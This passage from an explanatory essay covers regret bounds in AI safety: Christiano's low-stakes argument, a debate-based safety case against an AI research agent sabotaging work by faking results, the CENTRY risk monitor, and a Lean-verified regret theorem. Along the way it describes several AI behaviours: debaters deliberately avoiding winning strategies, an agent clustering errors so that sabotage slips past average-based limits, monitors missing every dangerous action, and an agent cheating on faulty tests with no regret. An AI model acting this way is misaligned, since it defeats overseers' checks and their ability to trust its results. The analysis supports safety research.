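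To make this exact, let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y in round t and an aligned system, one that acts as its developers intend, makes every later decision. Let ρ be the largest difference that one output can make to this utility, and k the number of rounds before training on a result can affect the system's decisions. Christiano's goal is a total utility within order

ρk√T

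of what an aligned system would achieve.

His argument begins with an aligned system making all T decisions and replaces its outputs with the real system's, one at a time. Each replacement loses the difference in Uₜ between the two outputs, and these differences add up to the total shortfall. Because Uₜ includes the later effects of each decision, an ordinary regret bound on these losses covers those effects, which it would otherwise leave out.

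If one decision can lose at most $10, retraining takes 100 decisions (k) and the run lasts a million decisions (T), the limit is $1 million, ignoring constants, compared with a greatest possible loss of $10 million. The limit is useful only if k is well below √T, which is 1,000 in this example. Decisions by every copy of the system count towards k, and one of Vaid's networks makes 1,280 submissions in five rounds.

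The regret bound is proved only for convex losses and a fixed comparator. For neural networks, Christiano offers a plausible but unproven informal argument that if gradient descent finds poor solutions, this should limit aligned and unaligned models alike, so training should still compete with the best model it could have learned. Nobody can calculate Uₜ, because some consequences take years to appear, so he settles for doing as well as the aligned system in expectation.

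The condition doesn't make a system harmless. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which people understand.

### The debate safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the low-stakes condition to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger is sabotage of the research, for example by faking results. Developers train the agent through debates between two AI systems, with a model of human judgement deciding the winner. The agent then works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a research paper before the developers reset everything. Debates also assess each of its actions, and training continues every k steps.

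The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, during deployment.
4. An error rate of ε is too low to cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

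Buhl and colleagues suggest that the overall claim could be a regret bound of order ρk√T + ρε′T. The second term grows in proportion to T, so the bound is not sublinear. With k = 100 and ε′ = 0.1%, the two terms are 100,000ρ and 1,000ρ after a million decisions. They are equal after ten billion decisions, and beyond that the second term, which comes from errors left over from debate training, is larger.

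Buhl and colleagues have not proved this bound. The first claim needs evidence that the debaters aren't deliberately avoiding winning strategies to keep training from reinforcing them, and Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get it. The second requires that human judgements have no large systematic errors and that small changes in the probabilities used in a debate don't change its outcome. They give no evidence for the latter. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

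For the fourth claim, they propose comparing the expected number of bad actions with the number needed for sabotage. This average can be misleading if errors cluster. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per session, has an error rate of 0.1% and needs ten bad actions to sabotage a paper. If errors are independent, the chance of ten in one session is about one in nine million. If the agent instead makes ten errors in every tenth session and none in the others, the error rate is the same but the chance is 10%. Resetting the data centre makes it harder to coordinate errors across sessions, but not within one.

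### Low regret and dangerous misses

Low regret doesn't by itself limit the most dangerous errors. Suppose a monitor checks a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and approves every one of the million, making 100 errors. A comparator that catches all 100 dangerous actions but raises 500 false alarms makes 500 errors, so the monitor's regret is −400 although it missed every dangerous action. Weighting misses heavily enough would reverse the ranking, but the developers would have to choose that weight correctly.

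Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that rates the risk from a system's data, hardware and models, and restricts them when a rating is too high. They prove regret of order √T if the losses are convex in the monitor's settings, a condition they say deep networks may not meet. They also warn that low regret doesn't guarantee safety at each step or imply that the monitor's interventions reduce risk.

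A separate bound covers the probability of a dangerous miss, which occurs when the true risk exceeds its limit but the monitor's rating does not. Developers have to establish this probability from evidence about the particular system. The regret theorem can't provide it, because the theorem uses costs predicted by the monitor's own model. A monitor that underestimates a danger can therefore have low regret and still miss it.

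CENTRY's per-step limits are as strict as a Bayesian guardrail's. If the permitted failure probability over 1,000 steps is 1%, each of the three sources of risk can contribute only about three in a million per step. Any error in the estimated probabilities must be smaller than that. Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested CENTRY on a large AI system.

*When accuracy hides risk* (2026) measures a similar gap in programs that check, during gallbladder surgery, whether the surgeon has a clear enough view of the anatomy to cut safely. The rate of false confirmations was about 10% overall, as intended, but between 17% and 21% on videos where experts disagreed. Certifying the disputed cases separately reduced this danger, but for one of the programs it also cut the share of safe views confirmed in time from 33% to 11%.

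### What a machine-checked proof covers

Li and colleagues checked all thirteen of their numbered results in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. Their main theorem bounds a form of policy regret, and the Lean proof shows that the bound follows from the theorem's assumptions. They also checked a concrete example that meets these assumptions, which shows that the assumptions are consistent with one another.

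The theorem allows the deployed agent to differ from the algorithm in the proof, a variant of Hedge with a growing set of policies. It starts with that algorithm's regret and adds an allowance for each difference. One allowance covers useful policies that the agent hasn't yet created, and others cover differences between the mathematical description and the running software. If the allowances add up to 0.05 per task, the bound on average regret never falls below 0.05, however long the agent runs.

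Li and colleagues call these allowances certificates, but point out that a certificate is a mathematical bound, assumed or derived from other conditions, "not an empirical validation". Lean can't verify that the allowances are right for a particular commercial agent, so the agent's developers would have to measure its behaviour or derive the allowances from its design.

The theorem also takes the scoring rule as given. If the rule gave full marks to any program that passed Vaid's faulty tests, the proof would still hold, and an agent that cheated on every task would have no regret.
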